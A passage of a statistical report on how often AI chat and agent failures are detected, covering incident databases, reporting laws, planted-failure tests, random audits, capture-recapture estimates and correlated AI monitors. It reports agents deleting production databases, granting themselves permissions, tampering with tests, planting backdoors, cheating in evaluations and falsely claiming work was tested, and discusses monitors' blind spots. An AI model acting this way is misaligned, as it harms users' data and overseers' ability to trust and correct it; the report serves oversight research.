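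Differences in detection may also explain why sources show different trends. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period while companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold. But OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, nearly matching the 5.8-fold growth in ChatGPT messages. A company that invests in finding problems can keep its count growing with use, while a database that depends on public attention may fall behind. The comparison is only suggestive, because the periods differ and moderation mostly concerns how people use AI rather than AI failures.

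### Databases built from news

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) came from the OECD's monitor of news articles. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose staff and contributors select entries from public reports.

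Companies contribute very little to the public record. The researchers matched 1,901 of the incidents with filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator before and after the event. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the event. Companies write these filings for investors, so a failure that harms somebody else may never appear in them unless it could also cost the company money.

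Most incidents are therefore recorded only if someone affected notices the failure and a journalist finds it interesting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this favours events that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, especially if they centre on a person. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The student could see the message, and any newspaper reader can understand why it was wrong. When an agent quietly gives itself permission to change files on a software project, there is no obvious victim, and a journalist would first have to explain what the permission does.

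News-based databases may therefore over-represent chat failures, unlike the collection of posts from X. Consistent with this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Spectacular agent failures do get news coverage, however, as the deletion of PocketOS's database did.

It is hard to check how many of the incidents in these databases involve chat and how many involve agents. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, the AI Incident Database has an optional classification that includes a judgement of autonomy, but the core formats of the OECD and AIAAIC databases don't explicitly record how an agent was involved.

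### A registry that codes autonomy

*The Agent Incident Registry* comes closest to separating chat from agent use. It holds 487 records, left after duplicates were merged among 602 candidates. It assigns one of four levels of autonomy to each of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself did something.

An "assistant" acts only during an exchange that a user started. An "approval-gated" system requests approval before taking an important step. A "semi-autonomous" system takes several steps on an assigned task without separate approval for each, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a production database. A "fully autonomous" system runs continuously without anyone approving its actions.

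| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated | 76 | 23 | 117 | 26 |
| Attacks in real use | 3 | 1 | 35 | 17 |
| Failures without an attacker | 4 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Records with actual harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |

Most of the apparent link between autonomy and harm comes from how people discovered the events. Security researchers usually report a weakness before anyone is hurt, and their reports and demonstrations make up 92% of the assistant records but only 44% of the fully autonomous ones. When the registry's makers reweighted the full catalogue so that every level had the same mix of discovery routes, the shares with actual harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These shares no longer rise steadily with autonomy, though some of the groups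 are too small to give precise figures.

Failures without an attacker are closest to the ones a shop owner would worry about, and semi-autonomous or fully autonomous systems account for 33 of those 38 (87%). The registry only includes records that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or access to outside data, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all such failures that agents cause. The registry would usually leave out a chatbot that gave wrong medical advice from its own training, however much harm it did.

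A single observer can also shift the figures. One independent security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding them raises the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%. The registry also lacks a count of agent runs. Its makers warn that people seldom report safeguards that work, and they advise against using the records to rank companies.

### Other collections of agent failures

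METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from companies. The 18 are a selection of the most interesting cases from those tests, in which METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta also took part in METR's assessment, but none of the cases comes from their publications. Ranking companies by this list would penalize Anthropic for publishing more than the others. METR writes that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

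None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. This is useful evidence about the failures on the list but weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to be listed.

A much larger collection, rewardhacking.org, gathers complaints from users. *Your AIs don't do what you want* (2026), by the site's makers, reports more than three thousand examples, from minor annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. Vaughan, in *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, counts 3,607 reports from January 2025 to June 2026, drawn from X, the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and GitHub, where developers report software faults. These sources favour coding agents, although the data don't distinguish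 coding agents from other kinds.

An AI model sorted the reports into 14 categories, which can overlap:

| Category | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | 43.4% |
| Destroying files, data or systems | 17.2% |
| Flattery or agreement with a false belief | 9.1% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |
| Hidden backdoors | 0.4% |

These shares depend on what users can see as well as on what agents do. Users usually notice when their files disappear, but an agent that tampers with a test makes its work appear to pass. A backdoor, a secret way into a program, is also meant to go unnoticed. The figures therefore don't establish how rare these hidden failures are. Vaughan notes that nobody has verified all the reports, that they lean towards dramatic failures, and that nobody knows how many agent sessions they were drawn from.

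### When a legal duty to report begins

Laws could fill some of these gaps by making companies report failures they would rather keep private. California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If a company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

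An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, written before the bill passed, gave the deadline as 15 days after the incident itself. That deadline would have given companies a reason to look for failures, because a company that took months to notice one would have been in breach. Under the enacted text, the 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. If the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic found in August had met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, the deadline would have been 15 days after that discovery.

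New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a somewhat broader trigger. The text on the New York State Senate website gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe it has. A company therefore can't delay its report by putting off a formal decision. But it still has to learn the facts first, and lawyers could disagree about whether it has done so if its monitor flags a transcript that no employee reads.

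Under both laws, then, a developer has to report only what it knows about, and neither reporting clause requires it to search its logs. A company that monitors its agents carefully could report several incidents while a careless competitor reports none, and comparing the two counts would mislead a regulator. The duty falls on the model's developer, so these clauses don't require a business that runs an agent on someone else's model to report anything, even though it may be the only one with the transcript. Such a business could report voluntarily in California, which accepts reports from the public.

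The public will see little of what companies report in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The law requires each report to state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but not whether the model was used for chat or as an agent. The summary may therefore provide some information about failures inside AI companies without allowing readers to compare chat failures with agent failures.

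### How a database can overstate agents' share and still miss most of their failures

Many agent failures stay out of public records because nobody reads the runs or because the transcripts are confidential. For that reason alone, a database with equal numbers of chat and agent incidents would understate agent failures.

Dramatic agent failures are easier to document than almost any failure in a chat. The log usually records which command did the damage, and the owner of the damaged system is often a programmer with an online audience. People who notice a wrong answer in a chat may find it too ordinary to post.

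Both arguments can be right about the same database. Suppose that chats produce 9,000 failures and agents 1,000, and that 50 of the agent failures are dramatic:

| Kind of failure | Number | Chance of entering the database | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 0.2% | 18 |
| Agent, dramatic | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Agent, quiet | 950 | 0.2% | 2 |

Agents cause 10% of the failures in this invented example but account for 22 of the 40 records, or 55%. Their share of the records is more than five times their share of the failures, even though the database misses 978 of their 1,000 failures. The average detection probability is 2.2% for agent failures and 0.2% for chat failures. The example at the start of this report had the opposite pattern, with chat failures eight times as likely to be recorded. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on the database and on how many agent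 failures are dramatic.

Combining several databases would only partly help, because failures that nobody noticed are missing from all of them. Posts from X may overrepresent agents and news stories may overrepresent chat, so a mixture could look more balanced than either source alone.

Dramatic failures can also distort trends. Suppose a new safeguard stops half of the 50 dramatic agent failures and none of the quiet ones. The expected number of recorded agent failures falls by 45%, from 22 to 12, while the true number falls by only 2.5%. The safeguard would have prevented serious damage, but anyone who used the database to judge how reliable agents are would greatly overestimate the improvement.

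## Measuring the probability that a failure is detected

To measure *d*, an analyst needs to know how many failures entered the record and how many occurred. The total that occurred is harder to find because it includes failures that nobody noticed. An analyst can plant a known number of failures, read a random sample of the runs that nobody reported, or estimate the total from the overlap between the failures that two detectors find.

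### Planting known failures

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes like the one in the shop owner's database by planting transcripts that contain the same mistake. It would take transcripts of faultless clean-ups, rewrite them so that the script merges any two customers with the same name, and slip them into the reviewers' normal queue. If the reviewers flag 35 of 50 planted transcripts, their estimated sensitivity to this failure is 70%. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%.

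The planted transcripts have to look real, including the agent's cheerful closing report, and the reviewers must not know which ones are planted. The test also has to be harmless. Anthropic's trial with planted commands changed only the text of a permission prompt, but a company cannot delete real customers' records to test whether they report the loss. Seeding therefore usually measures whether people or monitors notice a failure, not whether they attribute it to AI or publish it. If failures can enter the record only through the reviewers, their catch rate is an upper limit on *d* for that kind of failure.

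The result also depends on how hard the planted failures are to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The first set was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so Litvak made subtler errors, often by deleting text. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The first set alone would have given a far higher sensitivity for the same systems.

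All the systems together caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, the missing text was a statement that every measure and exclusion had been reported. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. It also cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether something was wrong or missing. A test that includes only visible mistakes could therefore overstate how well an AI monitor performs, especially at catching agents that skip a required review.

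Litvak considers correcting for the mix of errors. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error they find of that type would count as ten. But this fails for types that reviewers never catch, because there are no detected natural errors to multiply.

An early version of the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets contained different kinds of failure. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The 52 real cases include only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they are not a fair sample of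 natural failures.

Planted failures can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the check's weak points. The check's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

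### Why people miss more failures when failures are rare

Even realistic failures can give a misleading result if a test contains too many of them. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, that appears in only some of the images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. As the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

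Specialists at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed at work. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists knew the later session was a study.

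*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they saw one, but not consistently worse at telling targets from other items. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after each image whether they were right, and some recent experiments without such feedback found no significant shift. People who supervise agents seldom learn what they missed, so rarity may affect them less than it does people in many laboratory studies.

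However, most of those studies used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and serious agent failures may be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage X-rays for banned items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

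Unlike some other experiments, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about what causes the increase. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to people's attention drifting, which could easily happen to someone clicking through dozens of permission prompts.

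Participants in Zheng and colleagues' chat experiment caught a larger share of planted errors than the testers in Anthropic's agent trial did. But each participant received three replies, two of which contained an error, while each tester got one dangerous command in a whole session. Part of the gap may exist because failures were more common in the chat experiment, rather than because of a difference between chat and agents. People using an ordinary chatbot, where errors are less frequent, may notice a smaller share than the participants did.

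Frequent planted failures can also change the detection rate that a test is meant to measure. Many countries require airport security systems to project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to monitor how well screeners perform. To test whether such images improve detection, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. When the researchers added images that contained only one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a company keeps planting deleted databases, its reviewers' measured detection rate could rise while they remain just as likely to miss wrongly merged customer records.

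Telling an AI monitor that errors are rare can lower its detection rate too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model review 40 financial briefs, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the model corrected all 12. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

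This was a small study of one model, and the instructions also penalized each check, which made checking less worthwhile when the error rate was low. Still, a company that tests its monitor with planted failures should use the same instructions as in normal operation, including any statement about how rare failures are.

### Reading a random sample of runs

In a random audit, the auditor looks for failures that occurred naturally, so nobody has to design realistic ones. The auditor needs a complete list of the runs, their saved transcripts and permission to read them.

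Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs and genuine failure reports for 50 of them. An audit could estimate *d* as follows:

1. Set aside the 50 reported runs, which leaves 99,950.
2. Choose 2,000 of these at random and read their transcripts in full.
3. Count the runs that contain a failure. Suppose there are 19, or 0.95% of the sample.
4. Apply that share to all 99,950 runs, which gives about 950 unreported failures.
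5. Add the 50 reported ones, for a total of about 1,000. The true rate *r* is then about 1%, and *d* is 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

Another sample of 2,000 might easily have contained 14 or 25 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the number of unreported failures is about 570 to 1,480, which puts *d* between 3% and 8%. The company can be confident that most failures went unreported, but it can't tell whether *d* is 4% or 6% without reading more runs.

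This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only a share *a* of them, the number of unreported failures is 950 / *a*:

| Share of failures the auditor catches (*a*) | Unreported failures | Detection probability (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 1,190 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 2.6% |
| 25% | 3,800 | 1.3% |

An auditor who misses failures therefore makes the company's reporting look better than it is. The company can estimate *a* by planting failures in the sample or by having two auditors read the same runs. If it records which failures each auditor found, it can also use the number that both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives methods that need only each inspector's total, but notes that knowing the overlap should make the estimate more precise.

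False alarms have the opposite effect, and even a few can distort the result when failures are rare. If the auditor wrongly marks just 0.5% of faultless runs as failures, about 10 of the 19 marked runs are false alarms. The real number of unreported failures would then be about 450, and *d* would be 10%, not 5%. A second reviewer can check 19 runs quickly, so false alarms are much easier to correct than the auditor's misses, which could be anywhere in the other 1,981 transcripts.

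Audits are less useful for very rare failures. If one run in 10,000 contains an unnoticed failure that permanently destroys data, a sample of 2,000 runs has only an 18% chance of including one. An auditor who finds nothing can't conclude that the rate is zero. After *k* audited runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 3 / *k*. After 2,000 runs, that is 0.15%, which would still allow about 150 unreported failures in the example. With 50 reports, *d* could be as low as 25%. Lijo applies the same rule in reverse to show that a company needs about 3 / *q* audits in a row without an error to establish that the error rate is below a threshold *q*.

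The company can improve its chances of finding serious failures by reading more of the runs that seem likely to contain them. If 5,000 of the unreported runs deleted data, the auditor could read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 94,950. Each failure found in the first group would count as five in the estimate, and each found in the second as about 95. This gives a better estimate for runs that deleted data, but finding one more failure in the second group would add about 95 to the estimated total.

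A company can audit chats the same way. But chat logs contain less evidence of what happened next, so an auditor who reads chats and agent runs with equal care may catch a different share of the failures in each. The auditor would then need a separate value of *a* for each.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

If two detectors examine the same runs, the overlap between their catches can show how many failures both missed. Suppose that *N* failures occurred, one detector caught *n*₁ of them, the other caught *n*₂, and *m* failures were caught by both. The second detector's sensitivity is *n*₂ / *N*. If the failures that the first detector caught are neither easier nor harder than average for the second, the second should catch the same share of them:

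*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*

Solving for *N* gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if one reviewer finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they find 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unseen.

Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs. When the overlap is small, the estimate becomes unstable, and with no overlap it requires dividing by zero. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) describes a correction by Chapman that avoids this problem:

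*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, states the usual assumptions. The population must stay the same between the two counts, every member must have the same chance of being counted, the counts must be independent, and the analyst must match the two lists correctly. For AI failures, the lists must also contain no false alarms.

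The detectors' independence is easy to break. If a live monitor blocks a dangerous command, the user may never see it and so can't report it. The overlap will then be too small and the estimated total too high. If employees report failures because a monitor alerted them, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The detectors therefore have to work separately on the same cases, as they did in Anthropic's trial.

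### Testing the estimate on Anthropic's trial

Anthropic knew how many dangerous commands the trial contained, so we can use the results to test the two-detector method. The table compares the results with the numbers we would expect if the testers and auto mode had caught commands independently, each at its actual overall rate.

| Result | Actual number | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both caught the command | 137 | 127 |
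| Only the tester caught it | 6 | 16 |
| Only auto mode caught it | 800 | 810 |
| Neither caught it | 110 | 100 |
| Total | 1,053 | 1,053 |

An analyst who didn't know the true total would have only the first three numbers in the middle column. The testers caught 143 commands, auto mode caught 937, and both caught 137 of the same commands, so the estimated total is 143 × 937 / 137 = 978. That is 7% below the real total of 1,053, which seems fairly good.

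The estimate of unseen failures is much worse. The testers and auto mode together caught 943 commands, and the analyst would conclude that about 35 had escaped both. The actual number was 110, more than three times as many. The usual 95% confidence interval for the total, about 947 to 1,009, misses the true total of 1,053 because it accounts only for chance and relies on the false assumption that the testers and auto mode catch commands independently.

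The same problem affects auto mode's apparent sensitivity. Auto mode caught 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers caught (95.8%), but only 800 of the 910 that testers approved (87.9%). Its sensitivity over all the commands was 89.0%. An analyst who tested auto mode only on failures that people had noticed would conclude that it missed about 4% of dangerous commands, when it missed 11%.

Auto mode caught a smaller share of the commands that testers missed than of those they caught. If the two detectors' catches had been independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 trials. Some commands were probably harder than others for both detectors, which would explain why the overlap was 137 commands instead of the 127 expected under independence. The estimate of *N* came out too low because it divides by the overlap. Auto mode's apparent sensitivity came out too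 high because it is the overlap divided by the number of commands that testers caught.

The bias can be much larger when failures vary more in difficulty. In this invented example, two detectors each catch 80% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones, independently within each group.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the first detector | 400 | 100 | 500 |
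| Caught by the second detector | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Caught by both | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 500 | 735 |

The estimate is exactly right for each group but far too low when the groups are combined. Together the detectors caught 660 different failures, so the combined estimate implies that 75 escaped both, when the real number is 340. An analyst who can sort failures by difficulty should therefore estimate each group separately and add the results. This works only if both detectors catch some failures in every group. Both methods also leave out any kind of failure that neither detector can catch, such as the seven omissions in Litvak's test.

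### Two AI monitors may share blind spots

A company might try to avoid this problem by using two monitors built on different AI models. But models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items, about 5% of its test, that all nine of its AI judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The paper calculates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, this number is

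*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten other judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the instruction style or the random seed for training did not eliminate the shared errors.

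Using better models as monitors won't necessarily make the two-detector estimate of unseen failures more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Two accurate monitors could therefore catch almost all the same failures and also miss many of the same others. The large overlap in what they catch would make the estimate too low.

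Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same failures. A company could pair a monitor that reads transcripts with a program that compares the database before and after each run. The program could detect a missing customer record even if the agent's script looked reasonable. But both might still miss a false claim that the agent had tested its work, because the monitor might treat the claim as true and the database would look the same whether or not the agent had run the tests.

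### When a monitor catches everything people report

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of failure employees notice, but much weaker evidence that it catches other kinds.

In the two-detector formula, if the monitor flags every failure that employees report, the overlap *m* equals the number of reports *n*₁. The two cancel, so the estimated total is the number of real failures that the monitor flagged. The formula then implies that the monitor missed nothing, whether employees noticed almost every failure or hardly any.

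Suppose there were 1,000 failures, of which 100 were obvious and 900 were quiet. The monitor flagged all the obvious ones and 30% of the quiet ones, while employees reported 20 obvious failures and no quiet ones. The monitor would have caught every reported case, yet its overall sensitivity would be only 37%:

| | Obvious | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
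| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 270 | 370 |
| Reported and flagged | 20 | 0 | 20 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's monitor may be much better at catching quiet failures. It flagged cases that employees hadn't reported, but those cases don't show how many others it missed.

The estimate is also less certain when there are few reports. If employees had reported only 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its sensitivity to failures of that kind could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. If it had flagged all of 300 reported cases, the lower limit would be 99%, but it would still apply only to failures that employees notice and report.

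OpenAI could look for missed failures by reading a random sample of the sessions that its monitor didn't flag. If one in 10,000 of those sessions contained a failure, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting quiet failures would require far less reading, but OpenAI would have to show that the monitor catches real failures as often as planted ones.

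## Correcting observed rates when the detection probability is known

If analysts know the detection probability *d*, they can use the number of reported failures to estimate how many occurred. They first have to decide what to count failures against, such as messages, actions, runs or hours.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 chats and 1,000 of 100,000 agent runs contain exactly one failure each. A chat has three replies and lasts six minutes, while an agent run has 200 actions and lasts an hour. From these invented figures we can calculate three different comparisons:

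| Failures | Chat use | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Per conversation or run | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Per reply or action | 0.17% | 0.005% |
| Per 100 hours | 5 | 1 |

An agent run fails twice as often as a chat, but agents fail a fifth as often per hour and about a thirtieth as often per step. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure failure against different units. A shop owner who wants a clean customer database probably cares most about failures per finished job. If the job takes either one agent run or four separate chats, the chance of a failure is 1% with the agent and about 2% with the chatbot.

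Rates per run also depend on run length. With the 1-in-10,000 chance of failure per action from the earlier example, about 2% of 200-action runs contain a failure, compared with 18% of 2,000-action runs.

The detection probability has to be for the same unit as the count. In the earlier example of partial inspection, a person had a 5% chance of catching any one bad action but a 23% chance of catching at least one of five in the same run. If people report 50 such runs, dividing by 0.23 gives about 220 failed runs. Dividing by 0.05, the probability for a single action, would wrongly give 1,000.

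In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automated quality check on their company's food-ordering agent with a human review of the same conversations. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. Zhang and colleagues did not combine these results into a single detection rate because recurring problems and defects are different units.

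### Dividing by the detection probability

If *n* uses have a true failure rate *r*, we can expect *n* × *r* × *d* reports. Rearranging this gives the basic correction:

*r* = reports / (*n* × *d*)

The table applies it to another set of invented figures:

| | Chat use | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 50 |
| Observed rate | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Detection probability (*d*) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
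| Estimated failures | 500 | 1,000 |
| Corrected rate | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Chat appears to fail four times as often as agents before the correction, and half as often after it.

Dividing by 0.05 counts each report 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for failures that nobody reported. Survey researchers who interview one in 20 households in a district likewise count each interviewed household as 20. When the chance of being reported, *d*, varies between failures, each reported failure gets its own weight of 1 / *d*, and the sum of these weights is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average because a failure with a 5% chance of being reported adds 20 to the total one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, for an average of one.

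Like the correction Litvak considered, this one can't recover failures that have no chance of being recorded. Survey researchers choose the probability that each case enters the record, while people who study AI failures have to estimate it from audits or planted failures.

### Multipliers for unreported food poisoning

US health researchers have used this kind of correction for years to estimate how many people get food poisoning. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, describe the steps between an illness and its record. A sick person has to see a doctor and give a sample, a laboratory has to test for the right germ and find it, and someone has to report the result. In their surveys, 18% of people with mild cases (diarrhoea without blood) sought care, and 19% of those gave a sample. For severe cases (bloody diarrhoea), 35% sought care,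 and 36% of those gave a sample. About one mild case in 29 therefore produced a sample, compared with one severe case in eight.

Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) updated these estimates in a paper with the same title. For several germs, they predicted each patient's probability of seeking care and of giving a sample from characteristics such as age and symptoms. According to the appendix, they then divided by both probabilities, which works like Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

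| Germ | Confirmed cases per year | Multiplier | Estimated illnesses from food | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Listeria* (outside pregnancy) | 656 | 1.7 | 1,050 | 911–1,220 |
| *Campylobacter* | 72,218 | 52.8 | 1,870,000 | 696,000–3,760,000 |
| Toxin-producing *E. coli*, except type O157 | 15,648 | 42.7 | 271,000 | 97,200–546,000 |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | 811 | about 1,100 | 889,000 | 19,300–3,090,000 |

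The estimates exclude infections that people caught abroad or from something other than food, so they are smaller than the confirmed cases times the multiplier.

*Listeria* infections are usually severe enough that people see a doctor, so their multiplier is small. The last two rows change order after the correction, as chat and agents did in the invented example. But the multiplier for *C. perfringens* is much less certain. The only data on it came from recorded outbreaks, so the researchers took part of the multiplier from *Salmonella* and estimated the rest from other germs. The interval for *C. perfringens* is so wide that *E. coli* could still cause more illnesses.

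Multipliers also have to change when detection improves. Confirmed cases of the *E. coli* types in the table rose tenfold between the two papers, from 1,579 to 15,648 a year. Laboratories had adopted new tests that found these bacteria much more easily, and the multiplier fell from 106.8 to 42.7. The estimated number of illnesses rose only 2.4-fold, and Scallan Walter and colleagues think the new tests and better methods may explain some of that rise too. Better monitoring of agents could produce a similar jump in recorded failures.

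The method relies partly on asking people whether they had been ill. This works for diarrhoea because people know they have it, but users can't report AI failures they never noticed. Similarly, most people infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma* have no symptoms to report, so the 2011 paper estimated those illnesses from blood tests in a national health survey. The closest equivalent for AI is reading a random sample of transcripts.

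### How uncertain the corrected rates are

In the audit example in the previous section, a company had 50 reported failures and found 19 more in a random sample of 2,000 unreported runs, which gave a *d* of 5%. If the company uses this value to correct a later batch of 100,000 runs that also produced 50 reports, the corrected rate is 1.0%, but this estimate depends on three fairly small counts.

A count of *k* independent failures has a relative standard error of about 1 / √*k*. That is 23% for the 19 failures in the audit and 14% for each set of 50 reports. We square these errors, add them and take the square root, which gives a combined error of 30%. A more exact figure is about 29%, because the first 50 reports are in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction for *d*, so part of their error cancels. The 95% range for the corrected rate is roughly 0.6% to 1.8%.

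Collecting more reports would barely narrow this range. With 5,000 later reports, the relative error would still be about 26%, because most of it comes from the estimate of *d*. The company would narrow the range more by reading more transcripts, which would improve that estimate.

The comparison with chat is even less certain. If the company audited 2,000 unreported chats in the same way, it would expect to find only about six failures. The corrected chat rate of 0.5% would have a range of about 0.3% to 0.8%. Agents would appear to fail twice as often as chat, but the range for that ratio would be about 0.9 to 4.3, so the company couldn't rule out equal rates. If it read 5,000 transcripts of each kind, the range would narrow to about 1.1 to 3.6.

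These ranges account only for chance variation, not for failures the auditor missed or a change in *d* since the audit. Scallan Walter and colleagues handle some uncertainties of this kind by giving each input a range of plausible values, drawing from those ranges at random 10,000 times, and looking at how much the results vary. About 10% of their inputs came from judgement or other non-empirical sources, so their intervals partly depend on how well the researchers judged their own uncertainty.

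### Removing false alarms

The basic correction assumes that every report is genuine. Monitors also flag faultless runs, so we need their sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) to correct their counts. The share of runs that a monitor flags, *q*, consists of real failures it catches and faultless runs it flags by mistake:

*q* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

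*r* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version that may be easier to follow. We subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divide the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate.

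When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of 100,000 runs, or 1,200 runs, and has a sensitivity of 0.6:

| Specificity | False alarms among the 1,200 flags | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 0.995 | 494 | 1.18% |
| 0.990 | 997 | 0.34% |
| 0.988 | 1,200 | 0.00% |

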